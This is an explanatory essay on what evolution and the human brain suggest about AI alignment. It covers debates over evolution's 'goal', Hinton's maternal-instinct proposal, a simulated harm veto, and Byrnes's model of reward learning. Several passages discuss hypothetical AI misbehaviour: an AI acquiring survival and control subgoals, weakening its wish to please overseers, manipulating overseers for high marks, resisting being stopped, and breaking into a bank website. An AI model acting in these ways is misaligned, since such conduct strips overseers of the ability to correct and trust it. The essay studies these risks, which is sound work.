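Kaj Sotala objects to the argument's starting point in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023). Sotala argues that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. English peppered moths were mostly light until factory soot blackened some cities. Dark moths then escaped birds more easily and became common, and when the air cleared, light moths became common again. Sotala sees no single target, since selection favoured first one colour and then the other.

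The post gives an example in which a breeder wants light moths. One gene has a light version and a dark version, and the light version begins with 60% of the copies. The breeder lets all the light moths reproduce, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each of these moths contributes a hundred sex cells, the light version leaves 45 copies for every copy it began with, and the dark version leaves 32.5. These numbers are the two versions' fitness, and the light version's share rises to 67.5%. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and Sotala says it would be strange to describe this as selecting for fitness and getting light moths as a result.

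On this account, selection favoured many desires rather than a single goal that people could later abandon. These include the desires to have sex, to have children and to protect them, and people still have them all.

Sotala also disputes the idea that contraception suddenly broke a link between sex and offspring. Desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, since a baby dies if nobody looks after it. Foraging peoples limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide. An anthropology book that Sotala quotes reports infanticide in 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia during one period of fieldwork. Foragers, who have to carry and feed small children for years, tend to have fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Sotala concludes that humans have always weighed children against other things, and that most still want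 them. In a 2022 study, only 22% of people polled neither had children nor wanted any.

These facts weaken the popular version of the story, in which humans consistently acted to spread their genes until the contraceptive pill was invented. They fit the more careful version quite well, because people who weigh children against food, safety and comfort are not pursuing fitness as such.

A reader called leogao replied under Sotala's post that selection in the wild differs from selection by a breeder. A breeder's taste determines which moths are fit, whereas dark moths spread in a sooty city because they were better at surviving and reproducing. The favoured colour can change, but survival and reproduction still explain each change, so it is reasonable to call them what selection favours. Another commenter pointed out that selection can favour a conditional rule, such as growing long fur in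 the cold and short fur in the warmth. In principle, an enormous list of such rules would amount to pursuing fitness in every environment. No brain could hold that list, which may be why selection produced simpler motives.

leogao accepted that people still have the drives that selection gave them, but said that the argument had never required otherwise. Its claim is that the same drives now have different consequences. Sotala answered by separating two versions. In the weaker one, a process may favour a behaviour for its effects, but the behaviour will continue in new conditions even if the effects disappear, so developers can't assume that a trained goal will carry over as they intended. Sotala agreed with this. The stronger version holds that human behaviour has departed completely from what selection favoured, so an AI will probably depart just as far from its training. Sotala rejected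 that version, and suggested that an AI trained steadily on one thing might keep to it better than humans keep to their mixture of drives. leogao thought the weaker version was all that anyone needed in order to worry.

By the end, they agreed on most of the biology but disagreed about how far human behaviour had drifted, which depends partly on what counts as staying close. Most people want children and love the ones they have. Soares thinks this is not close to wanting one's genes to spread, although it sounds similar. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he asks whether parents would feel that nearly everything of value had gone if their children moved from living bodies to silicon and no longer had genomes. He expects most would love them just the same.

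Soares also claims, more controversially by his own admission, that the future would go badly if an AI cared about human welfare only in the way that people care about genetic fitness, because a powerful agent pushing its goals to extremes would widen any gap between those goals and ours. He accepts that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI might find human wishes just as incoherent and have no more reason to defer to them than people have to defer to natural selection.

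### Counting people or counting effort

Jacob Cannell thinks evolution succeeded in passing its goal on to humans. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by how many copies of human genes exist. On that measure, he says, humans score more than ten thousand times higher than a typical great ape species. If growing intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out that way, and they haven't found any. He admits that this evidence is biased, because a species that had failed would not be around to examine it.

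Cannell doesn't think condoms or people choosing not to have children show that evolution failed to pass its goal on to humans. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, so he regards individual failures to reproduce as a normal part of selection. He also thinks some people consciously try to spread their genes. If other safeguards begin to fail, he expects the genes behind that behaviour to become more common.

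In the most technical reply, a commenter called TekhneMakre said that selection raises a gene's share of the gene pool, not its total number of copies. Suppose carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but each copy of A slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. Gene B does the reverse, so its carriers have slightly fewer offspring than others, but each copy slightly increases the number everyone has. In a species that has already filled its habitat, A will spread until every member carries it, even if the species then dies out, and B will disappear. Selection within a species therefore doesn't favour a large population.

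Cannell replied with his own extreme case, in which a gene cuts a population from a million to ten while raising its own share to 100%. This would be a perfect result if success were measured by share, but he thinks anyone would call it a failure. That judgment is about what is good for the species, and genes can spread without benefiting the species. TekhneMakre describes selection more accurately, at least for competition within a species.

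Their later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), gets closer to the real disagreement. Cannell defines *B* as how well the state of the world suits human brains and *E* as how well it does by the standard of genetic fitness. He argues that people have been reshaping the world to raise *B* for roughly 10,000 years, and that *E* has risen enormously as well. He concludes that, however different the two standards are, the difference has done little damage so far.

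TekhneMakre answered that population growth may be a side effect. People develop farming and medicine for many reasons, and both also keep more people alive. This is instrumental convergence again, so we can't tell what goals people have from the fact that their population is growing and powerful. TekhneMakre suggested asking what people would do if they were trying to spread their genes, and whether they do it. A man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible would be very keen to donate sperm. A few men are, and some have committed crimes to father more children, but most show little interest.

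Birth rates don't settle whether evolution failed to pass its goal on to humans. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, notes that most countries are well below about 2.1 births per woman, the rate at which a population replaces itself. One commenter on Cannell's post put the world average at 2.3, without giving a source, and predicted that groups with more children would gradually replace groups with fewer. Another doubted this would happen fast enough, because culture spreads more quickly than genes and birth rates have been falling as countries grow richer. Some couples also have few children because they don't care about having descendants, while others have only two so that they can give each child more.

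Counting effort is more useful than counting people for judging whether an AI will adopt its training target as its own goal, and by that standard few humans adopted fitness. Cannell's count of people is more relevant to whether a mismatch must end in disaster, and it shows that a mismatch can coexist for a long time with a high score. But this is a single case, and it involves billions of people with different aims who limit one another. Cannell says the comparison no longer holds if one AI suddenly takes over. He likens that to one medieval person gaining magical power over the whole world, and puts the chance that the world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at 50% to 90%.

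TekhneMakre came to agree that "misaligned with evolution" was the wrong phrase, since evolution doesn't plan or care about the future. TekhneMakre instead proposed "selection-misaligned" for an agent that was selected for one thing but pursues another. The new term keeps the part of the argument that Sotala's criticism doesn't refute.

### Old drives and new behaviour

To avoid the question of whether evolution has a goal, Byrnes imagines Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn, an aversion to injury, a liking for sweet food and so on, and tested the design in the Africa of the time. Then she went away until 2025. On her return, she would find that people still like sweet things and hate pain, but she would also find ice cream, video games, astrology and hormonal birth control. She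 would certainly be surprised, but Byrnes thinks it's pointless to ask whether she would be pleased, because readers can give her whatever deeper wishes they like.

Surprising new behavior doesn't require a new drive. leogao's example is the eradication of smallpox. For most of history, nobody tried to eliminate a disease from the planet because nobody understood diseases well enough. A simple explanation for the change is that people had always had fear of death, curiosity and concern for others, and then learned a new way to act on them. This requires fewer assumptions than a sudden new desire to eradicate diseases. Motives this broad leave the choice of action to reasoning, so an agent's actions can change completely when it learns more.

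By itself, the human case shows at most that greater capacity can change behaviour enormously while innate drives stay much the same. It doesn't support the idea that intelligence creates new innate drives, but an agent with familiar drives may still behave in unfamiliar ways.

People can also change their innate drives. Byrnes points out that people who dislike their hunger take Ozempic, and people who dislike how their attention works take Adderall. They use medicine to weaken or adjust something innate, usually to get other things they want, such as better health or success at work. Foragers had a few psychoactive plants, but nothing that could reduce appetite so precisely.

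## The view that the brain shows a simpler system directing a cleverer one

Even if evolution failed to make people care about fitness, the drives it gave them still strongly influence a cortex that can learn calculus. Patel had this influence in mind when he wondered about "alignment success". His claim is about the brainstem and cortex of a single person, so it doesn't depend on whether a large human population counts as a success for evolution.

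### Patel's argument and Sutskever's puzzle

In Patel's example, the brainstem makes successful partners attractive, and the cortex works out what counts as success, which might be owning cattle in one society and working at a good law firm in another.

If Patel is right, a controller can direct a cleverer system without following its reasoning, by making the right one of that system's own concepts attractive to it. This would help a great deal with AI, because people may be unable to judge much of what a very capable system does. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has presumably formed a richer concept of honesty than its developers could write down. They might be able to attach a motive to that concept without defining it.

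Crude signals could even be an advantage. Sutskever said that complex mechanisms can be very useful, but that simple ones are useful in more situations. He thinks human emotions come mostly from our mammal ancestors, with slight changes since, and still serve people well in a very different world because they are simple.

Sutskever finds it mysterious how evolution produced social desires. A desire for good-smelling food is easy to explain. A smell is a chemical, the nose has a sensor for it, and the genome could specify how to connect that sensor to neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. No sensor detects a good reputation. Suppose a woman realises that her colleagues have stopped inviting her to lunch. She has used much of her brain to put together memories, faces and guesses about what other people think, and somehow the genome makes her care about the result. Sutskever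 believes that such desires evolved fairly recently, and notes that even people with serious emotional problems tend to have them.

He guessed that evolution might have hard-coded which locations in the cortex trigger reward. Neurons in the cortex connect mostly with their neighbours, so those that work on the same thing, such as speech, form a region, and the regions lie in much the same places in everyone. If the neurons at certain coordinates usually come to track social standing, the genome needs only a rule that makes activity there rewarding.

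Sutskever thinks this guess is wrong. Patel pointed out that in people born blind, another sense takes over the visual part of the cortex, and he doubted that they stop wanting others to like them. Sutskever thought the stronger counterexample was children who have had half of their brain removed. He said all the usual regions are still there but have moved into the remaining half. The guess may fail even if evolution marked a matching spot on each side, so that one survives the surgery. If the regions move, the surviving spot may no longer do the job that the rule relied on.

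Sutskever knows of no good explanation. Byrnes has proposed one, which the next section covers. Human social desires show that a motive can be attached to a learned concept, but without an explanation, developers can't tell from them how to do it or whether present training methods already do.

### AI as a further layer

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has made a similar comparison for years. organism.earth's *Elon Musk* quotes him saying in 2018 that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system". He told Fridman, in *Elon Musk*, that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". In his account, the limbic system does not understand what the cortex is doing. It is simply hungry, tired or lustful, and the cortex works to satisfy it. His favourite evidence is how much people think about sex when they have no intention of having children.

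Musk hopes that digital superintelligence could become a third layer that coexists with the cortex as peacefully as the cortex does with the limbic system. In a later conversation with Fridman (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he suggested that humans might be the AI's "source of will", and that a benign AI might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

Fridman objected that people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk answered that the desire for power is probably limbic too and that not everybody wants to relieve suffering, but he allowed that people have some "higher level goals", such as his own wish to understand the universe. If those goals come from the cortex, then the cortex does more than serve the limbic system. If they are limbic too, Musk needs a way to tell limbic motives from others, because otherwise nothing could count against his claim that the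 cortex serves the limbic system. It is also unclear whether people should want an AI that serves them in this way, since it might keep their limbic systems happy with drugs and flattery.

A human overseer would be very different from a limbic system because people communicate so slowly. Musk himself estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, and says that for an AI running at terabits per second this would be "like talking to a tree". The hypothalamus, by contrast, influences the rest of the brain continuously through nerves and hormones. Musk wants implants partly to speed up human communication, but when Fridman asked whether they would let people merge with AI, he said only that the chance was above zero.

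Tomer Barak, who advises a brain research centre at the Hebrew University on AI, cares more about how the layers connect. His 2026 blog post *Do We Still Need Scientists* compares AI to the neocortex, which grew around the limbic system without replacing it. People would still supply the sense of what matters. His model for the connection is the anterior cingulate cortex, which he says detects conflicts between emotion and reasoning and holds them open instead of settling them too early. A chat window only passes messages back and forth. Barak wants an interface that remembers a person's values, points out where the AI's output conflicts with them, and slows down when the stakes are high. If someone asks for help moving abroad for a better salary, it might remind her that last spring she wanted to live near her father.

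A LessWrong post that builds on Barak's essay argues that a better interface is not enough. It says human values should shape an AI's processing throughout, not just filter its output, because emotional signals in the brain affect which plans a person considers in the first place. The post acknowledges that neuroscientists have substantially revised the three-layer picture of the brain. It also calls current alignment training "bolted-on" compared with the long joint evolution of the cortex and limbic system.

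Barak's interface could make a cooperative AI more useful. But a warning that a plan conflicts with someone's values changes what the AI does only if the AI already gives those values some weight.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that trying to keep AI submissive would fail. Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports his warning that a much smarter system could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, which is an example of Bostrom's instrumental convergence. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares about people. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me,"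 he said, in a remark that Rogelberg (2025) also quotes in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) reports Hinton's account of how a baby directs its more intelligent mother. She can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares about it. He thinks an AI with such instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code. Most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instinct to make life easier, because they know the child would suffer.

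This reassurance rests on Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals. It holds if the AI cares about people in the right way. But an AI whose care was slightly wrong, say one that wanted people to be safe but didn't mind whether they were free, would have the same reason to protect that goal.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton's framing was wrong, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby has very little agency. It can get its mother out of bed, but it can't stop a vaccination by screaming. Hinton accepts much of this, since he told Zhao that humans would be the babies and not the masters. His comparison therefore gives more support to the hope that AI might look after people than to the hope that people will stay in charge. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships with AI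 than try to instil human values in it.

LeCun disputes the idea that smarter beings rarely take direction. Futurism quotes him saying that political, business and military leaders often have staff smarter than themselves. This is a fair counterexample to Hinton's "only model". But a minister who directs brilliant economists pays them, can replace them, and can ask one to check another's work. Hinton doubts that people will have that kind of power over superintelligence. According to TechCentral.ie, he wants AI to be more like a mother than an assistant, because "you can't fire your mother".

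LeCun also described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives people give them, within guardrails. The two proposals are less alike than he suggests, because an AI with the maternal instincts Hinton proposes would act for people without being instructed to.

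The TechCentral.ie article calls Hinton's metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine, but his argument would still work if he spoke of parents. The article also includes a more serious objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that maternal instinct is closely tied to chemistry and physiology. An AI might still come to care in some other way, but the example of mothers doesn't justify assuming that it will.

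Real mothers also don't always care as Hinton describes. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, writes that infanticide and abandonment increase when other forms of birth control are unavailable. The Ayoreo births that Sotala cites are an extreme case. To get the unconditional care that Hinton wants, engineers would have to make an AI's care more reliable than a human mother's.

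A baby benefits from its mother's brain, which evolution shaped long before the baby was born. Humans are in the baby's position with AI, but they would also have to build the system in the mother's position from scratch.

### A mother and child in a simulation

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, starts from this problem and reverses the roles. One neural network, the mother, teaches another, the child, to consider people's needs, and then leaves. In the simulated world, people sometimes ask for water, and the child must serve each request within two steps. The child can also earn a reward from a task of its own. Balogh compares the network to a child who would rather go on playing a video game.

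The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1 for how well it avoids harm, including later harm. A veto then excludes every action that scores below ½. If all of them do, only the highest-scoring actions remain. The child then picks the permitted action it values most for its own reasons. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the only permitted action is to replace the water. Carrying on with the game would hurt nobody immediately but would leave too little time to help.

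A veto is stronger than a system that weighs harm against reward. Suppose the child instead multiplied the value it places on each action by that action's score. If it values helping at 3 and the game at *x*, and helping scores 1 while the game scores 0.2, the child stops helping once *x* exceeds 15. With the veto, it helps however much it values the game. In an experiment with water and speech, Balogh's protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

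Balogh also proves that a learner whose objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to other people learns exactly the same behaviour if the harm labels change. This agrees with the claim that motives need a source, since such a learner would never come to care about other people just by getting better at its task.

In the simulation, the veto keeps people safe by blocking some of the child's choices, without making the child care in Hinton's sense. Hinton's mothers don't need a veto because they want their children to live. The guarantees apply only if the veto and the rules for updating the network stay protected. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto, and the experiments didn't measure whether the child was more capable than its mother.

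### Why the cortex stays in line

The brain's arrangement has lasted under conditions that may not hold for AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that the cortex and the limbic system share a body, so neither could live without the other, whereas a superintelligence might run a civilisation with no humans in it. The shared body matters because genes for a cortex that ignored hunger would tend to disappear as the people carrying them starved. Mothers and babies have separate bodies, but a baby carries half its mother's genes, so natural selection also works against mothers neglecting their babies.

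An AI and its overseer have no such link. An AI may depend on people for electricity and repairs, but this gives it only an instrumental reason to keep them well, and the reason disappears once machines can do that work.

The parts of the brain also evolved together. As the cortex grew, the structures that steer it could change too, and lineages in which the arrangement failed died out. Today's animals descend from the lineages that survived, so the arrangement may look more dependable than it was. Barak notes that the connection between these parts had hundreds of millions of years to become roughly right, while people are attempting something similar with AI in about a decade. Developers can discard a bad model far faster than evolution discards a lineage, but only if they notice the fault and can still act on it. Sutskever's observation that social desires evolved quickly is more encouraging,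 although a quick change in evolution can still take thousands of generations.

For almost all of that time, the cortex also had little power to alter the structures that reward it. A hungry person could fast for a day or think about something else, but could not turn hunger down. People may have kept acting on hunger mainly because they had no choice.

### A drug that turns down hunger

That has begun to change. Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, reduces appetite by imitating a hormone that the gut releases after meals. A man whose doctor has warned him about his weight might have dieted five times and given up each time because he was hungry. With a weekly injection of semaglutide, he might often forget about lunch.

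His cortex appears to have taken over. It modelled a signal that kept disrupting his plans, then found and used a way to weaken that signal. An AI that edited its own reward signal would be doing something similar.

But he takes the drug because he is afraid of illness, would like to look better, and wants to be at his daughter's wedding. Those reasons probably draw on innate drives as well. On this account, the cortex's planning has served several old motives by weakening another, and the cortex has not acquired any motive of its own. This explanation is simpler, and it fits Byrnes's view that all motives ultimately come from the steering subsystem.

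The older structures together may direct the man as much as ever, but hunger has lost much of its influence. A human overseer would probably be in a similar position, as one of several influences on an AI. Suppose an AI wants to finish its projects, learn new things and please its overseer, but the overseer's corrections keep interrupting the projects. The AI might weaken its wish to please, much as the man weakened his appetite, without gaining any new motive.

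The man would refuse a drug that stopped him loving his daughter, even if it made his life easier. His love for her is one of the things he considers when deciding which drugs to take, so he has a reason to protect it. He doesn't have the same reason to protect his hunger, which he values mainly because it keeps him fed. This supports Hinton's claim about mothers, but only for motives as central as the man's love for his daughter. To be protected in the same way, an AI's concern for people would have to be among the motives it used to judge changes to itself.

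Addictive drugs cause a different kind of failure. A heroin user may plan ingeniously to get the next dose, so reward still directs his cortex. But the drug produces the reward directly, whether or not he eats or sees his friends. Similarly, an AI that learned to manipulate its overseer into giving it high marks would still pursue its reward but defeat the purpose of the marks.

### What kind of director a human would be

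There are several ways to get more water into someone. Thirst makes water attractive. A doctor can explain why drinking would help, which works if the patient trusts her and wants to be well. A nurse can put in a drip over the patient's objections.

Greater intelligence affects these methods differently. Thirst works at least as well on a cleverer patient, because he is better at finding water. He may also see the sense in good advice, but he is harder to fool with bad advice and has more ways to avoid the drip. The hopeful reading of the brain relies on signals like thirst, which direct the cortex because they are part of what the person wants.

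The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that present AI safety relies on a language model interpreting its instructions and acting on them, whereas an elevator is safe because of how engineers built it. She argues that threatening an AI with modification or deletion can work only if it values its own survival and people keep a permanent advantage over it in information and physical power. The hypothalamus doesn't need such an advantage to direct the cortex.

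Sekatskaya's contrast is a little too sharp, because training also changes how a model responds to instructions. Developers who reward a model during training come closest to playing the hypothalamus's role, since they help shape what the model wants. But they shape it only indirectly, and the model may learn to want something that merely accompanied the reward. The hypothalamus also keeps signalling throughout life, whereas developers usually fix most of a model's settings before releasing it.

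Someone who gives instructions to a finished AI is more like the doctor, and someone who relies on an off switch is more like the nurse, so by default a human overseer has to persuade the AI or overpower it. If the AI already cared about the overseer, instructions could affect it as strongly as a baby's cry affects its mother. But instructions wouldn't create that care, just as crying doesn't create a mother's. Developers would have to produce it in training, and they don't yet know how evolution produced it in mothers.

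## The view that everything depends on how the steering signals are designed

Steven Byrnes has worked for years on how evolution produced this kind of care. His answer is part of a larger model of the brain, in which what an animal comes to want depends on the signals that train it. If he is right, we can't predict from the human brain whether a capable AI will be friendly, because the same learning machinery would produce very different desires under different signals.

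### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he puts more than 90% of the human brain's volume in the learning subsystem. Its connections start out more or less random, so the commands a newborn's cortex sends produce little more than twitches. Experience then adjusts the connections until the commands become useful.

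The remaining 10% or less, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genome. Byrnes compares these rules to the lines in a tax program that attach a certain form if the taxpayer lives in California. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another, when the body lacks food, produces hunger, rewards the cortex for finding something to eat, slows growth and dulls pain.

The steering subsystem also has its own senses. A dark shape expanding above a mouse is usually a diving bird, and a brainstem circuit makes the mouse run. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably be killed the first time it failed to run. Signals from the eye therefore go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a small structure in the midbrain. Taste signals likewise go to both the cortex and the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem.

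The neuroscientist David Linden regards this duplication as clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would deliberately build it into a machine. The visual cortex learns its own categories after birth, and nobody can predict which of its neurons, if any, will respond to expanding dark shapes. The genome can't connect an unknown neuron to the mouse's legs, so the escape reflex needs a detector that doesn't depend on learning. The cortex can learn things too specific for any inherited detector, like the smell of one particular tree.

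### Why the genome cannot encode a fear of debt

The same obstacle makes it hard for the genome to target most of what adults care about. People learn about money, promises and banks over many years, and where the cortex stores this knowledge depends on how learning unfolds. The steering subsystem receives signals about tastes, temperatures, pain and some crude shapes and sounds, but it has no detector for debt or popularity. Anyone who claims that people have an innate drive concerning such things needs to explain how the steering subsystem detects them. Sutskever's puzzle about reputation is an example of this problem.

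Byrnes's account relies on small circuits inside the learning subsystem that he calls thought assessors. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2024), he describes each one as a predictor that receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and learns to forecast one signal from the steering subsystem, such as fear, a fraction of a second ahead.

Suppose a person sees a spider scuttle across the floor, and an inherited detector in the brainstem triggers fear. Neurons in the cortex that were active just beforehand, including some that had learned to represent spiders and cellars, form stronger connections to the fear predictor. A week later, somebody tells the person, "There's a spider on your collar." The same neurons fire, the predictor forecasts fear, and the brainstem produces it. The person shudders before seeing anything, although neither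 the genome nor the brainstem contains the concept of a spider.

A fear of debt could develop in a similar way. A girl's parents might shout at each other whenever a letter comes from the bank. Her fear of shouting is innate, but her fear predictor learns to respond to the letters, then to the word "overdue", and twenty years later to her own bank balance.

The brainstem mostly acts on such forecasts, but it can overrule them. Byrnes illustrates this with a story told by David Burns, who has written about exposure therapy. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, so his drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved working near the ceiling. Byrnes suggests that the predictor kept forecasting danger until an innate circuit shut off the alarm because nothing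 was happening, and that the mismatch then retrained the predictor. He admits that this is speculation on top of speculation, and other theories of fear could also explain the story.

### Coming to want cake

One of these predictors forecasts reward, and it does roughly the job of the value function that Sutskever described to Patel. The textbook method for training a value function is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the learner works out how wrong its forecast was:

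*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *V*(now) is the learner's estimate, before the step, of how much reward lies ahead. *V*(next) is its estimate after the step, and *r* is any reward that arrived during it. The discount factor *γ* (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. *δ* (delta) is the prediction error, which is positive when things go better than expected. The learner then adds a fraction of *δ* to *V*(now). The activity of some dopamine neurons changes much as *δ* does.

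Byrnes's example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Suppose a man who has never tasted it walks through a bakery door, sits down with a slice and takes a bite. Circuits in his brainstem respond to the taste with a reward of 10. Assume that *γ* is 0.9, each estimate moves by half of *δ*, and both estimates start at zero. Nothing follows the bite, so *V*(next) is zero at that point.

| Visit | *δ* on going from door to slice | *V*(door) afterwards | *δ* at the bite | *V*(slice) afterwards |
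|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first visit, the door means nothing to him and the bite is a large surprise. On the second, sitting down with the slice is already better than he expected, because *V*(slice) is now 5, so the door begins to gain value too. After many visits, *V*(slice) settles at 10 and *V*(door) at 9, and nothing surprises him any more. He now likes the sight of a shop door, although his genome supplied only the response to the taste.

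This is too slow to explain Byrnes's own case, in which a single slice left him wanting another two years later. He thinks people can learn faster when a thought lasts until the reward arrives. Someone who feels cold downstairs may decide to fetch a sweater and keep thinking of it all the way up the stairs. When the sweater's warmth brings a reward, the credit can go straight to that thought. In the bakery, the thought "I'm going to have cake" would likewise last from the door to the bite. If we treat that thought as a single state, its value goes from 0 to 5 on the first visit. The man can then have the thought on his sofa and find it attractive.

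Byrnes then uses this account to explain planning. An idle thought of cake is mildly attractive, a workable plan to get some is more so, and the thought of phoning the bakery is better still, because each tends to come shortly before the next. The brain drops thoughts that score badly and keeps those that score well, so the man moves from daydreaming about cake towards ordering it. He can't decide to find the cake disgusting, because the predictors learn from the brainstem's signals and not from his wishes.

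The textbook formula trains *V* to estimate the sum of future rewards, but Byrnes suspects that brains estimate something closer to the next reward. If a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 for every second that it hurts, forty seconds of pain is twice as bad as twenty under the sum. Byrnes says that five minutes later he wouldn't remember whether it had hurt for twenty seconds or forty. The difference hardly affects the cake example, since the only reward there comes at the end.

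### The same learner with different rewards

Now suppose a second learner has the same formula and settings but a different reward function, the rule that decides which events produce reward. It gets 10 for burying a nut and nothing for sweetness. After enough time in a town with a bakery and a wood, its value for a slice of cake is still zero, and its value for a freshly dug hole is close to 10. According to Byrnes, people and squirrels differ because, although their cortices learn in broadly similar ways, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn, while a human's may reward high social status. AI researchers similarly use different reward functions to train one algorithm to play either chess or Go.

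In algorithms like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, motives have to come from the reward function. If every reward is zero, every *V* stays at zero and no action ever looks better than another. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes writes that if somebody set MuZero's reward function to return zero forever, it would emit random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice.

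But goals depend on experience as well as the reward function. The man's brainstem rewards sweetness in general, so if he had grown up beside a different bakery, he would crave a different cake. Some of Byrnes's critics think that experience matters more than the reward function.

### What programmers might put in

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually use the same principles as the brain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do whatever human minds can do. Its programmers would have to write its reward function. He sorts what they could put in that function into three kinds.

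- Some drives are necessary for intelligence. Curiosity is probably one. The machine may also need something to direct its attention, or it might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. The human brainstem seems to draw a baby's attention to faces and speech.
- Other drives are human but optional. Hunger and the fear of spiders belong here, and so do the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness.
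- Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to design a better solar cell.

Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that social instincts are optional. They can master science, carry out elaborate plans and answer questions about honour correctly, but they aren't motivated by honour. He also mentions a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and feels little negative social emotion. These cases show that general intelligence doesn't require typical social instincts, but not that it could develop with none at all. Byrnes himself remarks that sociopaths are still more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

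Byrnes expects the invented drives to prevail by default. Researchers who want an impressive machine will put in whatever intelligence requires, because the machine won't work otherwise. They don't need the human social drives, and nobody knows how to write them as code. The easy way to give the machine a purpose is to reward whatever its makers want more of. Byrnes jokes that if you kidnapped a machine-learning researcher and demanded an AI that makes a bank balance grow, the researcher would put the bank balance in its reward function.

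Such a reward would work well at first, because a weak system can raise the balance only in ways its makers thought of. A stronger system might borrow money or break into the bank's website. It might also see that people could stop it, which would give it a reason to resist them, as Bostrom and Russell described.

This forecast is partly about the habits of AI researchers, which can change. Byrnes replies that good intentions wouldn't be enough, because a drive to do what the supervisor wants is also an invented drive, and no one knows how to implement it. He does think some invented drives might be very good for safety if people can find them. His criticism of Hawkins comes from the same concern.

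### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes is interested in human social drives because they sometimes make people care about others for their own sake. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes a circuit that could produce this without any inherited concept of a friend or a reputation.

The process begins with inherited detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, touch or a human way of walking. Each detector can switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that roughly means "this is about another person". Predictors then learn to switch on the same signal when someone thinks of an absent person.

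Each of us has predictors that learn, from our own pleasure and displeasure, to recognise those states in the cortex. Byrnes proposes that when the signal for another person comes on, we stop attending to our own body for a fraction of a second. If a colleague looks tense, the idea of tension in the cortex at that moment is about her. The predictors still respond to it, and because the signal is on, the steering subsystem can use their output as information about the colleague.

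If she registers as a friend, her pleasure produces reward and her displeasure produces the opposite. These effects are reversed if she registers as an enemy. The more important the encounter feels, the stronger the effect, so a boss's frown matters more than a neighbour's.

The same circuit is enough to produce the desire to be liked. It is most active when somebody looks you in the eye or calls your name, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about you. A brain that gets reward whenever a friend seems pleased at such moments will learn to want friends to be pleased with it. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes separates the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

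| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval: you want to be liked and given credit | Sympathy: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer |

This would answer Sutskever's puzzle. The woman whose colleagues stopped inviting her to lunch doesn't need an inherited detector for reputation. Over the years, she has met thousands of pleased and displeased faces, and her predictors have learned which situations go with them, including being left out of lunch. People born blind could learn the same thing from voices and touch. The proposal also fits the case of children who have lost half of their brain better than Sutskever's guess does, because a predictor can learn from the relevant neurons wherever they end up, as long as some predictors survive.

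Byrnes also thinks the circuit explains some less attractive behaviour. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, a person can relieve the discomfort by helping or by looking away. People may also persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, deserves it, or isn't fully a person. He suggests that people often choose to help because they enjoy imagining that others will approve of their compassion.

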